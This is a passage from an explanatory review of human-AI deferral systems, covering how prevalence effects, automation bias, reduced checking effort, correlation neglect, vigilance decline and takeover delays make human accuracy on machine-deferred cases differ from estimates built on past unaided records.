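Pesenti and colleagues suspect a "test-taker's effect", in which students who notice that their last five answers on a multiple-choice test were all B doubt themselves and change a correct answer to break the run. Participants who expected a fairly even split of galaxies may have done something similar. Judging by the accuracies, people in the mostly smooth group called only about 57% of the galaxies smooth, when 90% were.

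The direct evidence for this explanation is weak. It comes from an exploratory analysis of trials where participants gave a different answer from the one before. In the two lopsided groups, these switches were more often wrong after a longer run of identical answers, but in the balanced group they were not. The same pattern could appear even if nobody distrusted long runs. In the mostly smooth group, the accuracies imply that about 98% of "smooth" answers were right, but only 20% of "non-smooth" answers were. Long runs tend to be runs of "smooth", so the switch that ends one is usually to "non-smooth", and usually wrong. The researchers don't regard the explanation as settled. Accuracy fell whether or not the explanation is right, and tiredness doesn't account for the fall, because accuracy stayed level across the session.

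### Why people usually miss rare targets

Research on visual search would have predicted the opposite result. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is known as the prevalence effect. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* cites a 2005 study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, in which detection fell from about 93% to 70% as the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%. A 2013 study found the same tendency in newly trained airport screeners, who looked through five sets of X-rayed bags, of which only the fourth contained many weapons. The screeners were better at spotting weapons in that set, and some of the improvement lasted into the fifth, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*.

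Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this in a working hospital. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal screening workload, slowly enough that only about 1% of all cases had cancer. Later, six of the hospital's fourteen participating radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Of the fifteen cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six laboratory readers.

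The comparison between laboratory and clinic is imperfect because the radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in a study and had no real patients waiting. Evans and colleagues reply that motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic. The problem would have been hard to avoid, since radiologists would notice at once if half the patients in a screening clinic had cancer.

Signal detection theory helps to show what changes when targets become rare. It separates how well people can tell targets from non-targets, called sensitivity, from how much evidence they need before reporting a target, called the criterion. If $H$ is the share of targets they report, $F$ is the share of non-targets they wrongly report, and $z$ converts a proportion to a position on the normal curve, then

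$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

A higher $d'$ means better discrimination, and a higher $c$ means more reluctance to report a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more reluctant to report them, by 1.8 standard deviations on average, but there was no reliable effect on $d'$. The 1.8 figure may be too high, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can be a sign that null results went unpublished.

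A change in the criterion reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so overall accuracy can be misleading. In the mammogram study, the false alarm rate was 27% in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic, although the difference was not statistically significant. If those rates held in a population where 1% have cancer, the radiologists' overall accuracy would be 73% in the laboratory and 80% in the clinic, even though they would miss two and a half times as many cancers in the clinic. An estimate of $\delta$ for a task like this has to count misses and false alarms separately, or weight each by the harm it does.

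(The same figures also put $d'$ at about 1.8 in the laboratory and 1.4 in the clinic. With only 50 cases of each kind that could be chance, but if it is real, something besides prevalence was probably helping the laboratory readers.)

### When each pattern should appear

Whether people adjust when targets become rarer depends largely on whether they get feedback. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, asked 25 novices and 21 medical professionals to identify blasts, abnormal cells that are often a sign of leukaemia, in images of white blood cells. Blasts made up half of the images at first and then a fifth. With feedback after every answer, both groups became more reluctant to call a cell a blast once blasts were rarer, although the professionals changed less. Without feedback, neither group's criterion for calling a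 cell a blast changed significantly. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study using images of skin lesions, found the same difference between feedback and no feedback, although the change without feedback was slightly in the opposite direction and again not significant.

The opposite effect is clearer when the categories are vague. Lyu and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people judged whether dots on a continuum from blue to purple were blue. When blue dots became rare and there was no feedback, people began calling more of the purplish ones blue, which psychologists call prevalence-induced concept change. A person who keeps answering "no" can conclude either that blue dots are rare or that they are saying "no" too often, and without feedback they can't tell which is true.

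The galaxy experiment fits this account well because the participants received no feedback, didn't know how many smooth galaxies to expect, and were judging a boundary that is often unclear. The account closely resembles the test-taker's explanation, since in both cases people distrust a lopsided set of answers, but it doesn't depend on the analysis of runs.

A clinic or platform is unlikely to give its staff feedback after every case. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals checking identity documents, points out that if anyone knew the right answer, there would be no need for a human screener. The same is true of most deferred cases. But knowing the base rate can have the same effect as feedback. Lyu and colleagues cite experiments in which people who knew that targets were rare missed more of them even without feedback. Knowing the base rate probably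 explains the mammogram result too.

A new content moderator who gets a queue that is 90% harmless, with no feedback and no warning, might start removing harmless posts. A moderator who knows that violations are rare is more likely to let some through. An experienced radiologist whose queue suddenly contains more disease may not shift in either direction. Lyu and colleagues suggest that clinicians are less likely to adjust to a new prevalence when they get no immediate feedback, in which case their old records could remain a good guide for a while. Their field already has something like a deferral system. In many large hospitals, an automated analyser screens blood samples first, and technologists see a set of images in which disease is overrepresented, while knowing that it is rarer among patients as a whole. The predictions about moderators and radiologists are extrapolations, because the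 blood-cell, mammogram and airport studies didn't involve deferral.

The order of cases can also matter. In the skin lesion study, people were more reluctant to report targets in a block of trials if the previous block had few targets and included feedback. In the blood-cell study, novices who began with feedback remained reluctant after the feedback stopped, even when half of the cells were blasts again. A person's accuracy on one case therefore depends partly on the cases that came before it, which the deferral policy helps determine.

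### Telling people that the machine deferred

The wording a deferral system uses to present a case can also change the human's answer. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, used photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. Most of the photographs contain no animal because heat or wind set off the camera. Their system defers the roughly 1% of images for which the model's score falls in an uncertain middle range.

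The researchers showed each of 198 online participants 80 deferred images and asked whether an animal was present. Each participant saw 20 images with no message, 20 with a note that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction, and 20 with both. They varied which images came with which message, so the comparison is between answers to the same images.

When people saw no message, they were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 61.9% when they were told only that the model had deferred. Accuracy was about 59% when they were also shown the model's prediction, and about 56–57% when they were shown only the prediction. Bondi and colleagues suspect that people who know the model deferred infer that the image is difficult and concentrate harder. They did not measure how long people spent on each image, which would have helped to check this.

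This is better evidence that $\delta$ can be negative than the delegation experiment. The researchers chose the 80 images so that the model was right on exactly half, which makes the human margin 8.4 points with no message and 11.9 points with the note. Estimating the gain on these images from answers given without a message would therefore miss almost a third of it. Across all the camera images the difference would be tiny, since only 1% of them go to a person.

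Hemmer and colleagues found no benefit from telling people about the delegation, but their experiment could easily have missed an effect of this size. Their two delegation groups differed by 0.8 points, with a margin of error of roughly 4 points either way if each group contained about a third of the participants. The tasks may also differ in a way that matters, since their system passed on images that people were likely to find easy, which gave people less reason to make an extra effort.

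The 34-point gap between the 61.9% and the 96.1% accuracy that Bondi and colleagues report for individual humans in the historical records should not be attributed to deferral alone. The higher figure covers all kinds of images, including the easy ones that the model does not defer. It also comes from volunteers on a wildlife project rather than paid participants recruited for an experiment. And the 80 test images were harder for the model than a typical deferred set, where it is right 57.7% of the time. Estimating $\delta$ from the records would require the volunteers' accuracy on those same 80 images, and the difference between the two groups of people would still affect the estimate.

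Showing the prediction did harm on images the model had got wrong. On those, people who saw only the prediction were right 41.9% of the time, 8.7 points lower than with no message. On images the model had got right, seeing the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points. One reason for the imbalance is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's wrong answers. Another is that people already agreed with the model on about 70% of the images it got right but only 45% of those it got wrong, so wrong predictions could change more answers.

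How much this matters depends on how often the model is wrong on the images it defers. In the experiment it was wrong on half, and the losses outweighed the gains by nearly 2 points. The same effects would leave a net loss of only about 0.7 points at the model's 57.7% accuracy on the full deferred set. Bondi and colleagues don't expect their specific results to hold for other datasets or for more expert users. When two specialists who work with Serengeti images took the same test, knowing that the model had deferred helped both of them, but the messages in combination had somewhat different effects.

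## Automation bias and reduced effort when the machine's answer is visible

In the camera-trap experiment, people who saw the model's prediction did worse on the images the model got wrong. Many deferral systems show people something similar, such as a risk score, a highlighted region or a draft report. The logs used for the offline estimate usually come from people who worked without any of these.

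A radiologist who sees a low machine score beside a scan may start from the score and adjust, instead of judging the image alone. Psychologists call this anchoring. If the scan looks settled, a thorough search seems less worthwhile, so the radiologist gathers less evidence. "Effort crowd-out" is this drop in a person's own information gathering when a machine's answer is available. The radiologist is then less likely to notice a wrong score, and human errors begin to fall on the same scans as machine errors. Parasuraman and Manzey gave a similar explanation in a 2010 review of automation in aviation, medicine and the military. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises their explanation as people accepting automated advice without checking because of how they allocate limited attention.

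### Why it matters which cases people get wrong

In the 1,000-case example, the machine alone is right on 900 scans and people alone are right on 880. The table shows one way their errors could overlap and what might happen if people read all 1,000 scans with the machine's answer visible.

| | Machine right | Machine wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer hidden: human right | 814 | 66 | 880 |
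| Answer hidden: human wrong | 86 | 34 | 120 |
| Answer visible: human right | 860 | 20 | 880 |
| Answer visible: human wrong | 40 | 80 | 120 |

People are right on 880 scans whether or not they see the machine's answer, so a study of their average accuracy would find no change. But they correct only 20 of the machine's 100 errors when its answer is visible, compared with 66 when it is hidden. An ideal policy, which deferred exactly the scans that only the human gets right, would reach 966 correct answers with the machine's answer hidden and 920 with it visible.

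Real policies select less well, but any sensible one still sends people scans on which the machine is often wrong. Here the 200 deferred scans contain 60 of the machine's 100 errors. People working alone get 164 of the 200 right. At the rates in the lower half of the table, they would get about 146 right (12 of the 60 and 134 of the other 140). Their margin over the machine on these scans falls from 12 points to 3, and the overall gain over the machine alone falls from 2.4 points to 0.6. So $\delta$ is 9 points, although average human accuracy across all the scans is unchanged.

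### Radiologists who see wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists were shown a suggested rating for each mammogram, which they believed came from an AI system. The suggestion was correct for all of the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

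| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The suggestions were right for 70% of those 40 mammograms. If the table's figures describe the same 40, the very experienced radiologists got about 71% right overall and the inexperienced ones about 62%. Someone who copied every suggestion would then have done about as well as the very experienced radiologists and better than the inexperienced ones.

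*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, warns against applying these figures to practice, partly because the system was a simulation. A 30% error rate would be high for a screening tool used on every patient, but it matches the machine's error rate on the 200 deferred scans in the example. A bigger limitation here is that every mammogram came with a suggestion. The experiment shows that radiologists depended on the suggestions, but not how well they would have read the scans alone, so it gives no value for $\delta$.

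*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) did include an unaided reading. Ten readers from the UK's national breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases while researchers tracked their eye movements. Six weeks later they read the same cases with a commercial AI that marks suspicious regions. The researchers had deliberately included many AI errors. On 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. Their eyes also settled on points in these images slightly less often, 0.44 times a second compared with 0.47. This change is small relative to the 32-point fall in sensitivity, so looking less probably explains only part of the fall.

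On 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%. The researchers suggest that people may dismiss false marks, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Both results would also follow if readers had become more reluctant to recall patients in the second round. This is hard to rule out because everyone did the unaided round first, and the researchers call for caution in interpreting the pilot study.

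Less experienced readers can have more trouble with false marks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable when they worked alone but only 23.3% with the mark visible. Very experienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable both times. Experience seems to protect people better against a false mark, which they can inspect and reject, than against a missing one. (A screening clinic that lets its model clear low-scoring scans avoids some of the second kind of error, since many of the model's misses never reach a radiologist. But they also never get a second look.)

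The same shift in attention helps when the AI's marks are right. In a 2025 study, AI support improved detection accuracy among 12 breast screening radiologists (HealthDay, *AI support improves breast cancer detection accuracy in mammography*, 2025). They spent more time on the regions the AI had flagged and less on the rest of the breast (AuntMinnie, *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*).

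### Better machines and less effort

A person's effort can also depend on how good they think the machine is. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to each review 44 job applications and decide whether the applicant's mathematical ability was above a threshold. The applications came from an OECD survey that had tested people's maths, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Recruiters worked with no AI or with one that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. Those with an AI knew how accurate it was. Everyone did 12 practice applications before the 32 that counted.

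Recruiters with the 85% AI followed its advice more often than those with the 75% AI. They also spent less time on each application and opened fewer of its sections. Their decisions were worse on a ten-point measure that combined correctness with confidence. Their decisions were also less often correct, but that difference was not statistically significant.

Jason Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration: is it better when the human is asleep at the wheel?*, calculates from the published regressions that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the worse AI and 74.4% with the better one. Copying the better AI every time would have scored 85%. Recruiters lost over ten points by overriding it, and Collins argues that they should have relied on it more. This is compatible with reduced effort, since recruiters with the better AI may have gathered less information and still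 trusted their own judgement too often.

(Dell'Acqua also estimates that following the better AI more often reduced accuracy. The method assumes that the AI's quality affected accuracy only by changing how often recruiters followed it. Effort changed too, so the estimate can't separate the two.)

If how much effort radiologists make depends on the machine's accuracy, logs of their performance can go out of date even in a clinic that already shows them the machine's score. Logs collected with last year's model may misstate how well they will perform with this year's better one, even if the display is the same.

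### Theories of effort under machine advice

Dell'Acqua explains the result with a simple model. A correct decision has a payoff of 1, and checking always reveals the right answer but reduces the payoff by $C$. If someone who has seen the machine's signal has probability $p$ of guessing right, checking raises their chance of being right by $1-p$, so they check only when $1-p$ is greater than $C$. With $C = 0.1$, a person who is 85% sure checks and gets the answer right, while a person who is 95% sure doesn't check and is wrong one time in twenty. A more precise machine makes people sure enough to skip the check more often, so team accuracy can fall as the machine improves, before rising again as the machine approaches perfection.

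*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who check a machine's work imperfectly and choose how much checking to do. The benefit of a given amount of checking is proportional to $1-p_a$, where $p_a$ is the machine's accuracy, because checking helps only when there is an error to find. If the machine's error rate halves, so does that benefit, but checking takes the same effort. The workers reason correctly and have no bias towards the machine, but a tiny difference in someone's skill at checking can move them abruptly from checking the machine's work to accepting all of it. The workers bear the effort of checking while the institution bears much of the harm from a mistake, so what suits the workers may not suit their employer.

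A paper from September 2026 asks more generally when advice can harm a person who reasons perfectly but finds information costly. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, judge only the quality of the final decision, leaving out the effort it took. Let $G(\mu)$ be that expected quality when a person starts from belief $\mu$ and then gathers as much information as they find worthwhile. Advice replaces the starting belief with one of several others, which average out to the original:

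$$\mu_0 = \sum_y \alpha_y \mu_y, \qquad \text{change in quality} = \sum_y \alpha_y G(\mu_y) - G(\mu_0).$$

Here $\alpha_y$ is the probability of receiving advice $y$, and $\mu_y$ is the belief it produces. If $G$ is convex (curving upwards), this change is never negative, so no advice can do harm on average. If $G$ is not convex, some possible advice does harm.

Chen and colleagues prove that $G$ is convex whenever the truth has only two possible values, such as disease or no disease, but it may not be when there are three. In their example, a patient may be at low risk (treatment is worth 1), be severely ill (3), or have a condition that makes treatment dangerous (−3). A doctor without advice would order tests. Advice can make the doctor confident enough to stop testing, even though the tests would have helped with the treatment decision. With four or more categories of unequal importance,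 advice can also draw effort towards a less important distinction.

Dell'Acqua's model has only two possible answers and still predicts harm. Its prediction differs from that of Chen and colleagues' model because the two make different assumptions about the effort of checking. Dell'Acqua assumes that becoming certain takes the same effort however much the person already knows. In Chen and colleagues' model, the effort depends on how much uncertainty the checking removes, so it falls once advice has settled part of the question. Reading a scan properly probably takes about as long whatever the score beside it, which is closer to Dell'Acqua's assumption. The two-answer theorem should therefore give a screening clinic little reassurance.

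### Radiologists who combine evidence badly

Advice can also do harm without reducing effort. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. They estimated the probability of each condition from the X-ray alone, or from the X-ray plus an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. Five chest specialists supplied the reference answers. The AI, which used only the X-ray, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

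Seeing the AI's probabilities moved radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but did not improve their average accuracy. Accuracy rose when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and fell when its probability was in the middle of the range. A typical deferral policy would leave the confident cases to the machine and send people the uncertain ones, where seeing the AI's answer made radiologists less accurate. Radiologists took about 4% longer with the AI, so reduced effort is an unlikely explanation for the lower accuracy.

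Agarwal and colleagues compared radiologists' estimates with and without the AI, using a model of the form

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b \cdot E + d \cdot \log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

Here $q$ is the radiologist's probability before seeing the AI, $p$ is the probability afterwards, and $E$ is the strength of the AI's evidence. A perfect reasoner would have $b = d = 1$ and count in $E$ only what the AI adds to what they already know. In the best-fitting version, $b$ was 0.26, $d$ was 0.88, and $E$ ignored any overlap between the AI's evidence and the radiologist's. Radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight and treated it as independent of their own evidence, although both came from the same image.

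Suppose that 10% of patients have a condition, a radiologist puts one patient's probability at 20%, and the AI puts it at 30%. Because 30% is above the base rate, the radiologist treats it as new evidence and moves to about 30%. But the AI's figure may come from the same shadow that the radiologist has already considered. It may even be lower than the AI usually gives for patients the radiologist rates at 20%, in which case the radiologist should adjust downwards. The researchers estimate that ignoring this overlap leads radiologists to adjust in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings. Accuracy fell in those readings when the AI was visible.

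Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, a February 2026 paper, derive conditions under which this mistake, known as correlation neglect, makes advice harmful. In their model a person and a machine each draw on a set of clues, and the overlap $\lambda$ is the share of the machine's clues that the person already has. Let $\tau_0$, $\tau_H$ and $\tau_A$ be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, of the person's information and of the machine's. A person who treats the two sources as independent has an expected squared error of

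$$\frac{T + 2\lambda\tau_A}{T^2},$$

where $T$ is the sum of the three precisions. The part containing $\lambda$ is the penalty for overlap. Without the machine, the person's error is $1/(\tau_0+\tau_H)$. Comparing the two shows that advice always helps if $\lambda$ is below one half. Above that, it helps only if

$$\tau_A > (\tau_0 + \tau_H)(2\lambda - 1).$$

With $\tau_0 = \tau_H = 1$ and an overlap of two thirds, advice gives the best result only when the machine's precision is between 0.67 and about 1.11, which makes it roughly as good as the person. Below that range advice doesn't help, and above it the machine does better alone. Once overlap exceeds 75%, there is no such range. A better model doesn't necessarily reduce the overlap, because a machine that collects more clues from the same source picks up clues the person already has and clues the person lacks in about the same proportion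 as before. A radiologist and an AI looking at the same X-ray presumably overlap a good deal.

### Doctors using language models

Recent experiments with professionals include some large average gains. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions alone and with help from a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, so unaided logs would have underestimated them by about 12 points. But physicians also followed some wrong advice, especially when it came with a citation that they judged supportive. With such a citation they adopted correct advice more often, 77% of the time compared with 34%. They also resisted wrong advice much less often, 35% of the time compared with 92%. (The physicians themselves rated the citations, so some may have called a source supportive because they already agreed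 with the answer.)

The same habits could reduce accuracy on deferred cases. Suppose the 164 of 200 deferred scans that people get right alone include 40 of the 60 that the machine gets wrong. Then only the human is right on 40 scans, and only the machine is right on 16. At the rates for advice with a supportive citation, seeing the machine's answer would lead people to correct about 12 of the 16 scans they would have gotten wrong, but to get wrong about 26 of the 40 they would have gotten right, leaving 150 correct. At the other rates, they would gain about 5 and lose 3, leaving 166 correct. Very persuasive advice can therefore raise average accuracy on ordinary questions, where the machine is usually right, and still lower it on the cases a deferral policy selects.

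Other recent trials found little harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a crossover trial in which accuracy was lost after AI assistance in 0.6% of observations, and only 0.2% met a strict definition of adopting the AI's error. Both percentages are of all observations, including those where the AI was right and there was no error to adopt. In Taib and colleagues' test set, by contrast, the AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases. The experiments broadly agree that professionals sometimes accept wrong answers. They disagree about the overall effect, probably in large part because the AI was wrong more often in some experiments than in others.

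### Under-reliance on good advice

People can also rely too little on a machine. In a 2015 paper, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. Psychologists call the tendency to reject algorithmic advice algorithm aversion. The recruiters who overrode the 85% AI and the radiologists who gave the AI a quarter of its proper weight both fit this description. So do the results of a trial by Goh and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium* (2026), in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 alone performed strongly.

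Under-reliance affects the offline estimate differently from automation bias. A radiologist who ignores the machine answers much as they would alone, so their old records remain a good guide and $\delta$ stays near zero. The clinic misses the gain from combining human and AI evidence, but its estimate never included that gain. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, the best possible combination scored 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

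Dell'Acqua proves that algorithm aversion improves decisions if checking always gives the right answer, because people who underrate the machine check more often. That assumption excludes cases where people override the machine with a worse judgement. According to Collins's figures, recruiters often did this.

The same person can both under-rely and over-rely on an AI. The radiologists underweighted the AI on average, yet they became less accurate on cases where it was uncertain. A clinic that tries to correct under-reliance by urging staff to trust the model more could further reduce accuracy on those cases.

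### Hiding the machine's answer

A clinic could hide the machine's answer on deferred cases, and Agarwal and colleagues' results favour this. They calculated the best way to divide chest X-rays between the AI alone, radiologists alone, and radiologists who see the AI's output, using the AI's probability to decide. When a missed diagnosis does little harm, the AI should handle nearly everything. As the harm from a miss rises, radiologists should handle up to 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's output. If radiologists combined the evidence perfectly, many more cases would go to radiologists who see the AI's output.

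This calculation is itself an offline estimate. It applies radiologists' accuracy on a mixture of cases to a system that would send them only some. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that such a system might change how difficult radiologists expect a case to be. Hiding the score does not solve this, because a radiologist who knows how the system works can still infer that the machine was uncertain. In the camera-trap experiment, knowing that the model had deferred changed people's accuracy even when its prediction was hidden.

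Hiding the answer also withholds any information the machine has that the person lacks. The 46 physicians would have missed an average gain of nearly 12 points. RSNA's *AI spots more lesions on mammograms* reports that Gommers, who led the 2025 eye-tracking study, and colleagues are testing whether to show AI output immediately or only on request. They are also trying to predict when the AI is uncertain, so that radiologists see its output only when it is likely to help. In a deferral system, this could mean hiding the output in nearly every case people receive, since those are the cases where the AI is uncertain.

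Another option is to ask for the person's own answer before revealing the machine's. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes one such proposal, in which radiologists record an impression before the AI output appears. This takes extra time, and people may cling to their first answer. But it gives the clinic an unaided and an assisted answer for each deferred scan, so the clinic can measure the effect of the display on those scans. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* also summarises, physicians improved whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, though neither arrangement clearly beat the AI alone.

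Accuracy records from before automation may not reflect independent judgements. UK breast screening uses two readers, and the second can sometimes see the first one's decision. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* found that agreement between readers depended on their relative experience and the order in which they read, but found no adverse effect on the service's outcomes. If a clinic's records come from second readers who could see the first reader's decision, hiding the machine's answer would leave people with less information than they had when their accuracy was recorded.

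## Vigilance, workload and taking over partway through a task

Hiding the machine's answer doesn't change people's other working conditions. Two radiologists who see the same scan on the same screen may still answer differently if one has been reading for twenty minutes and the other for seven hours. A deferral policy also affects these conditions, because it determines how many cases people get, how long they wait between them, and how much of a task they have missed before they take over.

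### Watching for rare events

In the 1940s the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study why people watching radar screens missed signals. In Mackworth's clock test, participants watched a pointer move around a dial in single steps and reported the rare occasions when it jumped two steps. Their detection accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour, then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Shorter shifts, breaks and feedback all helped.

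A detection rate can fall because people become less sensitive to targets, or only because they become more reluctant to report them, as when targets are rare. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces attempts to separate the two causes back to the early 1960s. According to *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025), many common tasks can't separate them because participants raise too few false alarms for a reliable calculation.

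Another reason for people to stop monitoring a machine is that it is usually right. In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published what they called the first empirical evidence of how this "complacency" affects performance. Participants worked on simulated flight tasks while an automated system monitored the engine gauges, and they had to notice when the automation failed. The system's reliability was constant for some participants and varied during the session for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant system were substantially worse at detecting failures than those with the variable one. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very well with either system.

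Steady reliability may therefore be worse for supervision than occasional bad spells, at least when the supervisor has other work. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reports complacency in experts as well as novices and concludes that simple practice can't overcome it.

Real medical work doesn't always follow the laboratory pattern. In *Fatigue and Vigilance in Medical Experts Detecting Breast Cancer* (2024), Taylor-Phillips and colleagues analysed 360 experts' readings of mammograms from more than a million women. As a session went on, the experts read faster and became more accurate, raising fewer false alarms with no significant change in the share of cancers they caught.

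One plausible reason for the difference is that a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader decides, whereas Mackworth's participants could miss a signal if their attention drifted for a second. A clinic's queue of deferred scans resembles the mammography session more than the clock test, so the vigilance decrement is probably a small part of $\delta$ there. Supervising a car that steers itself is much closer to the clock test. During a 40-minute drive in a simulated partly automated car, people got worse at detecting hazards over time and found the monitoring demanding and stressful.

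Nobody knows exactly why the vigilance decrement happens, even in the laboratory. More than 75 years after Mackworth's experiments, Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) still treat explaining it as a central problem in *Advances in vigilance research*. That makes it hard to predict how large the decrement will be in a job that nobody has studied.

### Fewer cases, harder cases

A deferral policy usually gives people fewer cases and makes the average case harder. The lighter workload should help, because long days and fast reading both seem to reduce accuracy. In *Long Radiology Workdays Reduce Detection and Accommodation Accuracy* (2010), Krupinski and colleagues had 40 radiologists and trainees look for fractures in bone X-rays before and after a day of clinical work. Their score fell from 0.885 to 0.852, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

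*Effect of Shift, Schedule, and Volume on Interpretive Accuracy* (Hanna et al., 2018) used records of 2.9 million examinations and found that longer shifts and higher volumes were associated with more errors. The association may not be causal, since a busy night in an emergency department may also bring in patients whose scans are harder to read. Speed had a much larger effect in *The Effect of Faster Reporting Speed for Imaging Studies* (Sokolovskaya et al., 2015), a pilot study of only five radiologists. When they read CT scans at twice their normal pace, their rate of major misses rose from about 10% to about 27%.

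These results are compatible with the mammography study, since a batch of mammograms takes far less time than a working day. They also suggest that $\delta$ can have either sign, depending on what the clinic does with the time it saves. In the 1,000-scan example, people's logged accuracy on the 200 deferred scans is 82%. That figure might be an average of 84% for scans read in the first half of the day and 80% for those read in the second. If the clinic keeps all its radiologists and they finish the 200 scans before lunch, deployed accuracy on those scans is 84%, and the gain over the machine alone is 2.8 points instead of the predicted 2.4.

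Now suppose that the clinic cuts its staff until each remaining radiologist reads as many scans a day as before, all of them hard. Radiologists used to have extra time for hard scans because easy ones took so little, and now they don't. If accuracy drops to 78% as a result, the gain over the machine alone is 1.6 points. The offline method gives both clinics the same estimate because they have the same model, threshold and old records.

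We can't tell from the studies above which of these outcomes is more likely, because none of the radiologists read a queue of only hard cases. Easy scans might be short rests or tedious interruptions.

Software developers already have some experience of this kind of change. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 203 people who use AI coding agents, which are programs built on a language model that write code, run commands and edit files on a developer's behalf. Although 83% agreed that agents had reduced their workload, 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding, and half of all respondents did both. Understanding code they had not written was the activity they most often found demanding. These are ratings rather than measurements of error, but they give a clinic some reason not to assume that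 a shorter queue will be less demanding.

### Taking over from a machine

In a task whose steps depend on one another, the machine may hand over to a person partway through. A driver who was reading a magazine when the car handed over won't know about the motorcycle that has been weaving between lanes, which they would have known about if they had driven the last ten miles themselves. People who have been supervising an automated process, or ignoring it, struggle to understand what has gone wrong and to choose the right response, which human factors researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem.

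Bainbridge described the difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). A person who controls an industrial process by hand carries a running picture of its state, and the next decision draws on that picture. Operators coming on shift would arrive at the control room a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for what the process was doing. An automatic system that fails gives them no such half hour, and it tends to fail in unusual conditions, when they need the picture most. (Bainbridge also warned that operators who rarely act lose their skill, a slower effect.)

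Endsley and Kiris tested the idea in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from specialists, until the system failed. Those with more automation were less aware of the situation, and lower awareness went with slower decisions after the failure. Awareness fell less when people kept more control over the decisions. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from actively working through information to passively receiving it. The harm they measured was in decision time, which matters far more for a driver than for a radiologist with an afternoon to spare.

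Driving simulators provide the most detailed measurements of takeovers. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*, combined 129 studies and found that drivers took 2.7 seconds on average to take over. But drivers don't necessarily drive well as soon as they take over. Merat and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to Manual*, found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after the automation switched off. At 110 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 1.2 kilometres in 40 seconds.

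Records of people driving unaided contain almost none of the unsteady seconds that follow a takeover. How much this distorts the offline estimate depends on how long the human keeps control. If a car hands over once and the driver continues for an hour, 40 unsteady seconds are about 1% of that time. If it hands over for a minute at every set of roadworks, the driver is unsteady for two thirds of the time at the wheel. A policy that switches often to exploit small differences in skill may therefore be giving control to people who are driving much worse than they did in the records.

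### Algorithms that learn when to switch control

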